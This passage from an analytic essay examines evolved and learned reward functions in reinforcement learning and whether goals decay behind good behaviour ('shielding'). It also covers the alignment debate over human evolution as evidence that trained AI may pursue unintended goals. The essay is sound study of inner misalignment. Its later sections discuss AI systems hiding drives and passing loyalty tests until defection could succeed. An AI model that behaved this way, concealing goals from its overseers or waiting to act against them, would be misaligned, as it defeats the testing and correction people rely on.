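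The sharpest remark came from Niekum, whose work Barto and Spector supervised. Niekum wrote that Ackley and Littman had used evolution to search for reward functions but "analyzed their results only in the context of evolutionary ...". This is largely fair as a description of how they explained their results. The Baldwin effect is an idea from evolutionary biology, and shielding concerns what selection does and does not preserve. They also did not ask Niekum's question, whether agents learned faster from an evolved reward than from the obvious one.

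The word "only" is too strong, however. Ackley and Littman's comparison of survival times tested methods as much as biology, and their learning rule came from their own research on reinforcement learning. Singh and colleagues' list of five also includes another paper by the pair, on adaptation in changing environments, which they presented at a genetic algorithms conference and published in 1991.

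Shielding is a practical problem for anyone who evolves rewards, although the remark treats it as a matter for biologists. If a search improves an agent's starting behaviour and its reward together, good behaviour can hide the decay of the reward. Niekum evolved only the reward function, and Singh and colleagues searched over rewards for learners that began each life without useful habits. Their agents depended on the reward to learn anything at all, so they had no inherited skill that could mask a bad reward.

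## What did later work on learned rewards keep, and what did it leave out?

Singh and colleagues found their best rewards by trying thousands of candidates. That is practical when a reward has only a few numbers to set, but not when a neural network calculates it from the pixels of a video game. In 2018 a group that included Singh used gradients to adjust such a reward while the agent learns. Other researchers went back to evolution, with much larger networks than Ackley and Littman had. Nearly all of these studies kept the two nested loops, in which an outer score shapes the reward that an agent learns from, but few recorded what happened to that reward once the agents were good at their task.

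### Learning a reward by gradient

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, gave their agent two networks. The policy network, with weights θ, chooses actions. The reward network, with weights η, produces an intrinsic reward for each action in each situation. Training alternates between two updates. First, the policy takes a step up the slope of the combined reward:

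θ′ = θ + α ∇<sub>θ</sub> J<sup>ex+in</sup>

J<sup>ex+in</sup> is the expected total of the designer's score plus a weighted share of the intrinsic reward, ∇<sub>θ</sub> is the slope with respect to θ, and α is a step size. Then the reward network takes a step, of size β, up the slope of the designer's score alone:

η′ = η + β ∇<sub>η</sub> J<sup>ex</sup>, where ∇<sub>η</sub> J<sup>ex</sup> = ∇<sub>θ′</sub> J<sup>ex</sup> × ∇<sub>η</sub> θ′

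The reward network never acts, so η can affect the score only through the policy. The chain rule therefore splits the slope into two factors, how much the score changes with the new policy and how much the new policy changes with η. The program can calculate the second factor from the first update.

An invented example shows the size of these steps. An agent goes left or right, and going left scores 1 point. The policy has one weight, θ, which sets the chance of going left through an S-shaped (logistic) curve. The reward network is a single number, η, which is added to the agent's reward whenever it goes left. At the start, the chance of going left is 50%, η is 0, and both step sizes are 1. The first update adds 0.25 × (1 + η), or 0.25, to θ, which raises the chance of going left to 56%. Each extra unit of η would have added another 0.25 to θ, and the expected score now rises by about 0.25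 points per unit of θ. Multiplying these two rates gives a slope of about 0.06 for η, so η rises to about 0.06 and the agent now gets a small extra reward for going left.

If the agent already goes left 99% of the time, the same calculation gives a slope of about 0.0001, more than 600 times smaller. The outer score then barely corrects a wrong value of η until the agent starts going left less often.

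Zheng and colleagues tested agents with a learned reward on 15 Atari games. These agents outscored ordinary agents in all of them, and by more than 10% in nine. But the researchers tried several settings of their method for each game and reported the best, while the ordinary agents kept their default settings. Tuning may therefore explain part of the gain. They did no such tuning for five simulated robots that received their score only every 20 steps, and the learned reward helped four of these robots and hurt one.

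In a further test on the robots, the policy learned from the intrinsic reward alone. Compared with learning from the combined reward, it did about as well on three robots, better on one and worse on one. This is close to how an ERL agent learns, entirely from an internal measure, except that a written score kept correcting the robots' intrinsic reward throughout training.

### What a reward can hold after many lifetimes

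The 2018 method fits a reward to one agent during one run. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, returned to Singh and colleagues' setup of many separate lives. Each life begins with a random policy and a new task from a family of similar ones, and only the reward network carries over. The network receives the agent's whole history, so it can reward the same act differently at different points in a life. A life consists of many short attempts, or episodes, and the outer score is the total task reward the agent collects across them.

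The researchers looked at what the rewards had picked up in four grid worlds:

- In a set of rooms with an invisible goal, the reward favoured unvisited places until the agent found the goal. After that it favoured going straight there.
- In a room with three objects, two varied widely in value from life to life and the third was always bad. The reward led agents to try each of the two uncertain objects and then keep returning to the better one. It discouraged visits to the bad object from the start.
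- In a room with a key and three locked boxes, the key was worth nothing in itself. Agents that learned from the score alone never learned to open a box, while agents with the learned reward fetched the key first.
- In a room where two objects swapped values every 250 episodes, the reward for the agent's current favourite turned negative a few episodes before the swap. The agent's habits loosened, and it adapted faster.

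A single fixed reward function produced both curiosity and its later loss. An observer who sampled the rewards at only one age would therefore be misled about what the agent was learning to pursue.

The rewards also worked for unfamiliar learners, including agents that had reversed controls, could move diagonally, or used a different learning algorithm. A rival method that transfers a trained policy learned faster on the original tasks but did poorly with reversed controls. Zheng and colleagues describe this as the difference between knowing "what" to do and knowing "how" to do it. An ERL genome holds both kinds of knowledge, in its evaluation weights and starting action weights respectively.

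In *Evolved Policy Gradients*, Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2018) used the outer loop to evolve the agent's whole loss function, not just its reward. The loss was a network that took the agent's recent experience as input and output the number that gradient descent then reduced. On several simulated robots, new agents trained with the evolved loss had no access to the task's reward, yet learned faster than agents trained on the reward with a standard method. The outer loop had needed the reward to select the loss, much as selection in ERL needs births and deaths that the agents never learn from. The loss worked only on the family of tasks it had evolved on and closely related ones.

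### Rewards evolved in games with many players

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to play capture the flag in a version of the video game Quake III Arena, where the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing, because one result per match gives almost no guidance about the thousands of actions in it.

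The researchers therefore gave each of 30 agents its own table of values for 13 game events, such as picking up the enemy flag or tagging an opponent. The inner loop trained each agent to collect these values. The outer loop compared agents by their estimated chance of winning. When one agent was clearly weaker than another, it copied the stronger agent's policy and table, and the program then changed some of the values at random. The trained agents beat strong human players. The best comparison agents with a hand-made reward levelled off below them, but those agents also differed in other ways.

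Unlike a newborn in ERL, the copy receives everything the stronger agent has learned, so good behaviour and values spread together.

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) used a similar system to study cooperation among five players. In one game, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earns nothing. In another, apples stop growing back where players pick too many. Each player's reward was the apples it collected, minus any penalties, plus the output of a small evolved network whose input was how well every player had recently done.

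When each agent had its own reward network and met others at random, the networks evolved to be selfish and did little to promote cooperation. Cooperation appeared when all five players shared one reward network, which was selected based on the group's total score. It also appeared with individual networks if the program matched cooperative players with one another. The same inner learning algorithm produced selfish or cooperative agents, depending on how the outer loop measured fitness and which agents played together.

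*Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang, 2021) is a much smaller study, which searched eight possible rewards for the game of Pong. Each reward was 0 or 1 depending on which of three regions the ball was in. When selection favoured losing, the surviving reward was 0 in every region. An untrained player loses anyway, so this outer goal required almost nothing of the reward.

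### Who cites Ackley and Littman

The papers that cite Ackley and Littman mainly treat their work as a precedent. Jaderberg and colleagues mention it once, when noting the potential of combining learning and evolution, and cite Singh and colleagues for the idea of an internal reward. Houthooft and colleagues list it among "additional evolutionary perspectives on reward learning". Muszyński and colleagues describe both networks in Ackley and Littman's evolutionary reinforcement learning (ERL), but call Singh and colleagues' 2009 paper the closest in spirit to their own.

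Leite, Candadai and Izquierdo's *Reinforcement learning beyond the Bellman equation* cites ERL as an early actor-critic system, in which a "critic" network judges the actions of an "actor" network. This describes well how the evaluation network works. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also describes the two networks, and adds that evolution slowly aligns an agent's reward with its fitness. Shielding would be an exception to this alignment, but none of these passages mentions it.

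Neither paper by Zheng and colleagues cites Ackley and Littman. Wang and colleagues don't cite them either, though they do cite Hinton and Nowlan for the two timescales of learning and evolution. Several researchers seem to start the relevant history around 2010. *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022) begins its account of optimal reward design with Singh and colleagues' 2010 paper. A NeurIPS reviewer of *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) named a 2010 paper by Sorg and colleagues and a 2016 paper by Guo and colleagues as the closest earlier work.

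In 2018 Khadka and Tumer also used the name "evolutionary reinforcement learning" (ERL), for a method that evolves a population of policies alongside an agent trained with gradients. Both the policies and the agent use the task's own reward, and no goals evolve. A reader who looks up ERL today may easily find this later method first.

Neglect of earlier work is a wider problem in research on evolution and learning. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* evolves the starting weights of networks that then learn. In eLife's public reviews of the paper, one reviewer wrote of its algorithm, "I think it is a rediscovery". The reviewer argued that Hinton and Nowlan's individuals already inherited a starting point for learning, that a 2020 method was nearly the same, and that the paper left a long line of related work uncited. This is one reviewer's opinion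 of an unrevised paper, which is about inherited starting weights rather than inherited goals. The reviewer's list of neglected work does not include Ackley and Littman.

### What happens to a reward once behaviour is good

The most important ERL observation for alignment is that the evaluation genes for food began to vary once agents approached food from birth. To look for the same change in a later system, a researcher would need a system where skill accumulates alongside the reward, and would have to record the reward throughout training. The table compares six of the studies on these points.

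| Study | Cites Ackley and Littman for | What it reports about the learned reward or critic | Does skill accumulate while the reward changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues (2018) | Not cited | Average reward for each action at the end of a good run | Yes |
| Houthooft and colleagues | Evolutionary work on rewards | How strongly the loss changes a policy, early and late in evolution | Only in one variant |
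| Jaderberg and colleagues | Combining learning and evolution | Values of three events throughout training | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Not cited | Final weights | Yes |
| Zheng and colleagues (2019) | Not cited | Rewards at different points in an agent's life | No |
| Leite and colleagues | An actor-critic precedent | What evolved critics compute and teach | No |

Only the work of Jaderberg and colleagues meets both conditions. Their agents' reward for picking up the enemy flag was high early in training and later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for losing a flag both roughly doubled. The agents began defending their home base more often at about the same time, which suggests the larger penalty had some effect on play.

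Chance could also produce changes of this size. An agent had to play 1,000 games between rounds of random changes, so a line of descent had at most about 450 rounds in the 450,000 games of training. In each round, a value had a 5% chance of moving up or down by 20%, which makes at most about 22 moves. Over that many moves, a value with no influence on winning could easily halve and would sometimes double. The published plot covers three of the 13 values, too few to separate selection from drift.

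A version of the restart test suggested for ERL would separate them better. An experimenter could continue training some skilled agents with their late values and others with early values, then check whether the late values gave any advantage.

In the cooperation study, Wang and colleagues found that the first-layer weights of their evolved reward networks had taken arbitrary positive values, which they attributed to a lack of evolutionary pressure. Because players were drawn at random, it made little difference which co-player a weight applied to. Their design could also hide a poor reward network. Each episode paired five policies with one reward network from a separate population, so that network's fitness depended partly on skills the policies had learned under other networks.

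Houthooft and colleagues came closest to ERL's design in a variant that evolved the starting policy together with the loss. They compared scores and found that an evolved starting policy helped most in tasks that need little exploration. They could have tested for shielding by training randomly initialized policies with losses from late in this joint evolution, and checking whether they learned less well than policies trained with losses that had evolved alone.

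In another experiment, the researchers found the opposite weakness, a loss that worked for new agents but not for skilled ones. The loss had evolved to train agents for 128 updates. When they continued training towards 1,536 updates, performance declined and eventually collapsed, much as Godzik and colleagues' robots went wrong after the age at which selection had tested them. They fixed this by starting training runs during evolution from policies that earlier runs had trained. Selection then also tested the loss on skilled agents, and new agents kept learning past the old limit.

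However, changing a reward's weights does not always change what agents learn. Leite and colleagues evolved 20 critics to train agents to balance a pendulum. The critics computed quite different functions, but the agents learned similar things from them. Some of the late variation in ERL's evaluation genes may likewise have made no difference to what agents learned, so a count of varying genes could exaggerate the decay. A better measure would be how often one evaluation network rates a move as an improvement while another rates the same move as a setback.

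*Breaching the Bottleneck* (2024) considers how a species' dependence on reward might change as it evolves. It proposes that a species first discovers useful behaviour by learning from reward, and that evolution then gradually builds other information into the learning process, so that the species relies less on explicit rewards. If this is right, selection on any inherited reward should also weaken over time, which is the condition that shielding requires.

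### The case for the engineers

These researchers could fairly say that the older work deserved no more than a citation. Most of them wanted agents that score higher or cooperate better, and ERL's tiny networks were little help with a three-dimensional game. The 2018 gradient method builds on Sorg and colleagues' work on planning agents, which Zheng and colleagues credit. Houthooft and colleagues also solved their problem with long training runs without citing the earlier robot experiments in which the same problem had come up.

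Shielding is also irrelevant where every agent begins with a random policy, as in the 2019 study by Zheng and colleagues. The defence is weaker where skill and reward develop together. A designer who only wants the finished agents to win matches may not care whether the agents' internal values still make sense. But those values matter if someone trains the agents further, moves them to a new game or uses their reward to train a new agent, and the match results would not reveal a problem beforehand.

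## Why do alignment researchers disagree about evolution as evidence?

Alignment researchers also debate how an outer loop shapes what an inner learner pursues, but their usual example is human evolution. Natural selection favored traits that helped people reproduce, yet people want many other things. Some researchers take this as a warning that a trained AI may also pursue goals other than the one it was trained on. Others reply that evolution and AI training differ too much for one to be good evidence about the other.

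### The argument from human evolution

Evolution selected human ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, a measure of how well an individual spreads its genes, both through its own children and by helping relatives have theirs. A taste for sugar and fat raised fitness when calories were scarce. People still have that taste now that calories are plentiful, and they act on it even when it makes them ill. They also use contraception. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains this using a distinction from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, that organisms execute adaptations rather than maximise fitness. Taste buds exist because sweet food helped ancestors reproduce, but they respond to sugar whether or not eating it helps now.

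*Are humans misaligned with evolution?* sets out the argument that nobody should expect AI to be aligned by default, because in the one known case of a process that created general intelligence, the resulting minds did not pursue what the process had selected for. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, use the comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The AI company Mechanize, which criticises the book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, summarises its argument as saying that nobody will easily predict what a trained AI will do once it has more power, just as nobody could easily have predicted that humans would enjoy ice cream.

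Hubinger and colleagues also used the human case in 2019, but they noted that machine learning may differ from it. Early humans could not learn from their senses that DNA existed, so a goal of spreading it would have needed a complete inborn description. Goals about food and pain can have shorter descriptions because humans can already sense both. Machine learning need not have this problem, since the training data may contain plenty of information about the training objective.

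*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that people regularly give up fitness for other things. The second is that the future would go badly if an AI valued goodness only in the way that people value fitness. Critics of the evolution argument mostly accept the first claim. An answer in *Natural selection vs gradient descent* (2023) calls evolution "a perfectly fine example" of the point that a system trained on a reward need not adopt that reward as its goal. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* (2023) rejects the usual form of the argument but accepts a weaker one.

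Hardly anyone disputes that evolution can produce organisms whose goals differ from what selection favored. Researchers disagree about how often this mismatch occurs and whether it carries over to AI training. A single species is too few to estimate a rate, and the mismatch in that species could have many causes.

### How much can a genome specify?

One common objection is that the human genome is too small to describe human values. In the discussion of *The heritability of human values* (2022), one commenter compared roughly 25,000 genes with roughly 100 trillion connections in the brain. The commenter guessed that describing the inborn reward system would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. The genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, so it holds about one bit for every 16,000 connections. Most of what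 an adult wants must therefore depend on learning. But thousands of lines of code can still describe a few quite specific inborn goals, so the size of the genome does not rule them out.

In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Alex Turner argues that the genome cannot attach a feeling to a learned concept because it cannot specify in advance where in the brain the concept will form. This objection would hold even for a much larger genome. Suppose a layer of 100 units starts each life with random weights, and one unit comes to respond to the thought of death. Which unit does so will vary between individuals, so a gene that attached fear to unit 37 would be right in about one birth in 100.

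Turner allows that the genome could wire a detector for cute faces to cells in the retina, because the senses' connections are in predictable places. But on this view, the genome could not detect that someone is thinking about family, status or cheating on a partner. Turner also considers whether concepts form in roughly the same place in everyone, and replies that the brains of people born blind are organised very differently. If caring about others depended on checking a fixed location in the brain, people born blind should lack some of it.

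Turner offers three options. Either the genome solved this problem and AI developers can too, or it solved the problem in a way they cannot copy, or it never solved it and human values come from simpler inborn machinery plus learning. Turner favours the third. Turner first put the chance that evolution had found some way round the problem at under 4%, raised it to 8% after a conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo, and later lowered it to 3%. These numbers are not based on a calculation, but they show how little weight Turner gives to the first two options.

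One commenter replies that the genome doesn't need to encode where a learned concept will form in the brain. It can supply a crude detector that fires in roughly the right situations early in life, and learning can then link the reward to whatever learned unit fires at the same time. The commenter calls this proxy matching and gives the example of imprinting, in which a newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees, usually its mother but occasionally a person. Another commenter points out that animals regulated hunger and other bodily needs long before they had complex brains, so the genome could tie learning to those older signals. Both replies are plausible for some motives. They also narrow the disagreement, since Turner accepts that crude inborn signals influence what people come to value and denies only that genes can pick out the finished concept.

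*The heritability of human values* uses behaviour genetics to criticise Turner and Quintin Pope's theory that values form mainly through learning. But learned values can also be heritable, because heritability measures how much of the variation between people is associated with variation in their genes. If one person's genes make novelty more rewarding, that person may learn to value travel, and the value will be partly heritable even though no gene encodes anything about travel.

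If Turner is right, the gap between fitness and human values partly reflects an obstacle specific to genomes. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the trained network's own weights, wherever its concepts form. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy*, an essay written in response to the 2025 book, adds that a current language model can define inclusive genetic fitness, which no early human could do, but warns that having a concept is not the same as being motivated by it.

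### Learning within one life

Steven Byrnes objects to the comparison for a different reason. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes identifies three parts of the analogy and predicts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, will not have all three:

- People run an outer algorithm that searches automatically for an inner one.
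- The outer algorithm does most of the design work, and people do not understand the result.
- The inner algorithm is the finished intelligence and works without the outer one.

Byrnes expects engineers to design the learning algorithm themselves, as they have nearly always done. Learning algorithms rest on fairly simple principles but take a long time to run, so testing millions of them automatically would be a poor use of computing power. In the comparison Byrnes prefers, the engineers take the place of evolution, their code corresponds to the genome, training to learning within a lifetime, and the trained system to an adult's way of thinking.

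ERL would not count as a full case of the evolution analogy by this standard, because Ackley and Littman wrote the learning rule and selection only set the weights. Their program is closer to an engineer's automated search for a good reward and starting policy.

Byrnes writes that he has no idea whether AI developed in this way would be easier to make safe than the alternative, and that both routes involve very difficult inner alignment problems. His objection therefore changes which evidence is relevant, but it does not show that trained systems will have the goals their developers intend.

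Pope's main objection is that evolution makes far more updates in the inner loop, where individuals learn, than in the outer loop, where selection acts. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second would make about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Selection then takes one step, and death erases what the individual learned, except for whatever culture passes on. AI developers have no reason to train like this. Pope cites a nested-loop method that used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop than in its outer loop, and a later study that removed nearly all of the inner computation and got about the same performance.

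The essay is mostly about whether AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead, but Pope applies the same reasoning to values. He argues that ancient and modern humans are the results of two separate training runs, because every modern person learned from birth in the modern world. The usual account treats them as a single system, trained in the ancient environment and then released into a new one. The worry about AI is that one trained system will behave differently when its situation changes. A modern person likes ice cream because the same learning machinery that ancient humans had produced different results from different experience.

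This is a good reason not to treat ice cream as a direct example of a trained system failing after release. But there is still a mismatch between selection and the inherited reward, which is present before the individual has learned anything.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution provides no evidence* (2023) that Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases, since mechanisms always differ somewhat. Pope replied that his own essay had rejected two particular patterns of argument. One takes the sudden growth in human abilities as evidence for a similar jump in AI, and the other tries to defend evolution as a guide to other aspects of AI.

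Changes in AI have reopened part of this dispute. A commenter on Pope's essay asked whether language models that reason at length before answering bring back the two loops, with the reasoning as an inner process that training shapes according to its results. Another replied that training can still adjust the model based on the content of its reasoning, whereas natural selection does not transfer an animal's experiences to its offspring's genes, and that the model does not start from scratch each time it reasons. In the discussion of *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, Charlie Steiner suggested that evolution might be the better comparison for future systems that do a lot of learning about how to learn. How well the analogy fits therefore depends on training methods that developers have not yet settled on.

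### A process with nobody in charge

Evolution also had no designer to notice that something was going wrong. A summary of Pope's position in the discussion of *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* again uses the example of ice cream, which did not exist in the ancestral environment, so selection could not act against a liking for it. AI developers, by contrast, can create the situation they are worried about and penalise the wrong response.

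In a related argument against Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the philosopher William MacAskill argued that developers can test a model in many different environments. Rob Bensinger of MIRI responded in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), agreeing that engineers have many tools that evolution lacked. He argues that evolution illustrates a narrower point, that the link between a training target and the goals of a much smarter trained mind is complicated and depends on details.

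Bensinger then restates the argument without evolution. Training for success tends to produce many internal drives that happen to balance out during training. Existing AI systems already show signs of such drives, and developers' fixes tend to hide the problem without removing its cause. Testing is also limited, because a system can be tested only under conditions that differ from the ones that matter most. If a ruler gives a general one new soldier a day, the ruler can test the general's loyalty every day, but the early tests all take place when the general could not win a coup. Passing them doesn't establish that the general will stay loyal once a coup could succeed.

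MacAskill replied in the comments that he does take the risk seriously and has put it at roughly 1 to 10%. He doubts that anyone can be so confident that all the safety work people might do, including work with AI's help, will be insufficient. By this stage the two sides disagree very little about human evolution. Bensinger's restated case depends on what current systems are like and whether fixes last, and experiments on those systems are more direct evidence on both questions than any analogy.

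*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* suggests comparing AI development to dog breeding instead of natural selection. Breeders choose both the environment and the traits they reward, as AI developers do, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. The essay calls this only partly reassuring, because a superintelligent dog might prefer a world with better owners than humans. Like MacAskill, it assumes that the people in charge can see the trait they want. Breeders can select dogs that behave well in front of them without knowing whether they have also changed what the dogs want.

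### Did evolution fail at all?

Some writers deny that human evolution is a failure of alignment. *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023) measures success by the number of gene copies and finds that humans are more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) objects that evolution has no goals, so treating fitness as something people were supposed to want is misleading. It also argues that a stronger human drive to reproduce in the distant past might have resulted in fewer people alive in 2026, because people's other motives led them to do things that greatly increased the population.

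The last point follows the same logic as the optimal reward framework, in which a limited learner can be fitter if it pursues something other than fitness. But the large human population shows only that human motives have spread human genes well so far, not that people aim to spread them. A developer who relied only on good results would be like an observer who judges ERL's inherited goals by how well the population is surviving.

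The objection that evolution has no goals is correct, but it weakens the comparison with AI training less than it seems to, because a loss function has no goals either. Both are rules that determine which variants persist, and one can ask what the resulting system pursues in either case.

### What rerunning evolution could add

The simulations seem to have had little part in this debate. Turner's essay, Pope's 2023 essay and the essay on selective breeding do not cite ERL or any other simulation of evolved rewards. These are only three texts, and other participants may know the work well. The omission is still surprising in Pope's case, because the essay discusses experiments with nested loops, all of them from machine learning.

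Several of the disputed claims are about causes, and researchers cannot go back and vary those causes in human history. A simulation would be useful mainly because an experimenter can rerun it with one thing changed.

Simulations could help test Pope's point about the two loops. An ERL agent learns for a few thousand steps per generation, compared with Pope's 1.2 billion updates. An experimenter could vary the learning period across otherwise identical populations and measure how far the evolved goals drift from anything that helps survival. If the drift grew steadily with the amount of learning per generation, that would support Pope's view that the imbalance between the loops is responsible. If the drift stayed the same, the imbalance would be a less likely explanation.

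An experiment could also test the distinction between one training run and two. It could use Kanagawa and Doya's agents that evolved a liking for pitfalls, with the food now spread evenly so that pitfalls no longer showed where it was. One group would be newborns with the evolved reward, which would learn in the new world from the start, like modern humans in Pope's account. The other would be adults that had learned in the old world and entered the new one with their learning switched off, like a trained AI after release. The newborns would show the harm from the inherited reward, and the adults would show the effect of habits formed around it.

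Adding a breeder to ERL would address Bensinger's claim that fixes can hide a problem. The experimenter could remove young agents that approach carnivores from some populations, and agents whose evaluation weights rate carnivores as good from others. Both groups would then live and learn for much longer than usual. If the first group avoided carnivores early on but later approached them, while the second kept avoiding them, correcting behaviour would have left the bad goal in place. The result would also show how much a developer gains from inspecting goals directly, at least in a program where that is easy.

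Mechanize complains that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could prove wrong. With a simulation, researchers can write down a prediction about the evolved goals before the run. Kanagawa and Doya in effect did this, and what selection favoured predicted the reward for food well but the reward for movement poorly. The evolved rewards were therefore only partly predictable, and a longer series of such predictions would be more informative than labelling evolved goals "predictable" or "unpredictable".

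### What their genomes leave out

None of these experiments would test Turner's objection, because further runs of ERL could not show whether evolution can attach a reward to an idea that each individual has to learn. An ERL genome specifies every weight in a newborn agent's networks, and each input arrives at the same place in every agent. The networks have only one layer of weights, so the agents form no concepts between their senses and the score. An evolved liking for plants is therefore a case Turner already accepts, in which genes attach a reward to something the agent senses directly.

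The absence of the obstacle Turner describes makes one result more informative. If Ackley and Littman were right about shielding, inherited goals can decay even when the genome controls every weight and nothing is hidden from it. Turner's obstacle would then be one of several sources of mismatch, and a training process that avoided it could still have others.

Testing the objection would take a different simulation. Agents would have larger networks than their genomes could describe, and they would recognise food only by a combination of features that they had to learn. In some populations, every newborn would start with the same weights, so that the concept of food tended to form in the same place in each network. In the others, the starting weights would be random at each birth. In half of the populations of each kind, agents would also inherit a crude cue for food, such as a smell that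 accompanies it early in life. If Turner's argument is right, a reward tied to the learned concept should evolve without the cue only where the starting weights are the same. If proxy matching works, the cue should allow that reward to evolve with random weights too.

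## Which causes in the simulations also operate in gradient training?

Rerunning ERL with one change could show why its inherited goals decay. To apply the answer to networks trained by gradient descent, a researcher must also show that the same causes operate there, or that the result would hold despite the differences. In *Simulation models as opaque thought experiments*, Di Paolo, Noble and Bullock treat a simulation as a thought experiment whose consequences follow from its premises, but not obviously. A simulated result is therefore a reason to expect the same elsewhere only if the premises responsible for it hold there too. ERL has dozens of premises, from the size of a meal to the learning rule, and most of them probably have little to do with how goals decay.

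### Rats, mice and trained networks

The philosopher Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries* deals with this problem in general, and Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, sets out its main example. Aflatoxins, poisons produced by moulds, cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice, and an experiment on people would be unethical. One policy, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that a result carries over unless someone knows of a relevant difference. It doesn't help in choosing between the rat and the mouse, and it makes extrapolation easiest to justify where people know least. The opposite policy is to demand proof that the whole process is the same in people. Steel calls the resulting problem the extrapolator's circle, because anyone who knew the whole process in people would not need the rats.

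Steel's solution, comparative process tracing, is to compare the stages where differences are likely and would change the result. Mice, rats and humans process aflatoxins similarly at first, but in the next phase of metabolism mice detoxify them very effectively, while rats and humans do not. Rats are therefore a better guide to human risk than mice, although nobody traced the whole process in people.

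Shielding, the decay of goals behind good behaviour, also happens in stages. An agent has a goal separate from its behaviour, and the behaviour becomes good enough to do without the goal. Selection then stops correcting the goal, random changes damage it, and the damage later causes harm. In AI, the early stages of the corresponding process are easier to check, because developers write the update rule and know exactly how training changes a weight. They have much more trouble finding out what objective, if any, a trained network ends up with. Steel recommends comparing late stages where possible, because earlier differences should show up in them. Comparing update rules can reveal a break in the process, but it can't establish that the later stages are alike.

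An experiment on a small trained network would have to meet the same standard. The philosopher Emily Parke argues that whether an experiment gives better evidence than a simulation depends on the context. A small network trained by gradient descent has the same update rule as a large one, so it is a better guide than ERL to how neglected weights change, but not necessarily to abilities that only the large network has.

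### What a counterexample can refute

A simple model can refute a universal claim without resembling its target. Kanagawa and Doya's simulation refutes the claim that selection for survival always removes a liking for harmful things, because agents evolved a positive reward for eating poisonous food in most of the runs that included it. It also refutes the pessimistic claim that an outer loop never produces the same goal reliably, since a liking for food evolved in all five runs of their basic world.

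But few people defend such sweeping claims. These counterexamples don't refute the claim that selection usually removes harmful likings, or that gradient descent always does. The counterexample must also be sound, and shielding in ERL is inferred from which genes varied. Geoffrey Miller, in *Artificial Life as Theoretical Biology*, complained that most artificial-life work lacked the methodological sophistication to count as good theoretical biology.

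More realistic simulations would help only up to a point. As Bullock explains, the biologist Richard Levins argued that no manageable model can maximise generality, realism and precision together. Researchers could read the goals of Ackley and Littman's agents from a list of 28 numbers. If the agents had had billions of weights, they would have resembled modern networks more closely, but nobody could have read their goals this way.

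### A separate network for goals

Selection could set the weights of an ERL agent's evaluation network, but it could not remove that network or merge it with the action network. An ordinary network trained by gradient descent has no separate evaluation component unless its designers add one, and ERL cannot show whether an ordinary network would develop an internal objective by itself.

Shielding also depends on this separation, since a goal can decay while behaviour stays good only if damage can affect the goal without affecting the behaviour. If a network's liking for food and its skill at approaching food depended on exactly the same weights, damage to one would harm the other, and training would correct both. Real networks could lie anywhere between complete separation and complete overlap.

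Some AI training does use a separate evaluator. Developers often train a reward model on people's ratings of a language model's answers, then train the language model to score well with it. The reward model usually stays fixed during this second step, like an evaluation network during an agent's life. However, it doesn't pass through generations of mutation, so it cannot deteriorate through neglect. Its scores can still become unreliable, without any change to the reward model, if the language model starts to produce answers unlike the ones people rated.

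A single training run has no births. What an ERL agent learns is lost when it dies, whereas gradient descent keeps what the network has learned in the same weights that it goes on adjusting. The Baldwin effect therefore has no direct counterpart in an ordinary run, but a network can also reach a state in which its behaviour is good and needs little correction.

### Survival and a stated loss

Selection in ERL acts on an agent's whole genome, so a harmful evaluation weight can spread alongside excellent action weights. Gradient descent uses an explicit loss and computes its slope for each weight separately, so it can lower one weight and raise another in the same update. An agent's success in ERL also depends on what the other agents are doing, whereas an ordinary network's loss does not.

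Both processes test behaviour for a limited period, though. Nothing that happens after the scored part of a training episode affects the loss, just as nothing Godzik and colleagues' robots did after their tenth trial affected selection. If an episode ends after 100 actions and a habit does harm only from action 150, the gradient contains no information about the harm. This limit comes from what the outer loop measures, not from how it changes the weights. A network may still behave well after action 100, but training has not tested it there.

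Evolution and gradient training also have trouble when two signs of success always occur together, as food and pitfalls did in Kanagawa and Doya's world, but the effects can differ. In an invented example, a network responds to two cues that are always equally strong, and the loss is lowest when their weights add up to 1. The loss has the same slope for both weights, so if both start at 0, gradient descent brings each to 0.5. Mutation can change one weight without the other, and selection only keeps their total near 1, so weights of 3 and −2 do as well as 0.5 and 0.5.

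If the two cues later stop occurring together, the network trained by gradient descent responds moderately to either one, while the evolved network responds strongly to one and avoids the other. Knowing that the cues were indistinguishable during training is enough to predict some mismatch in both systems, but predicting its size and direction also requires knowing the update rule.

### Agents too simple to plan

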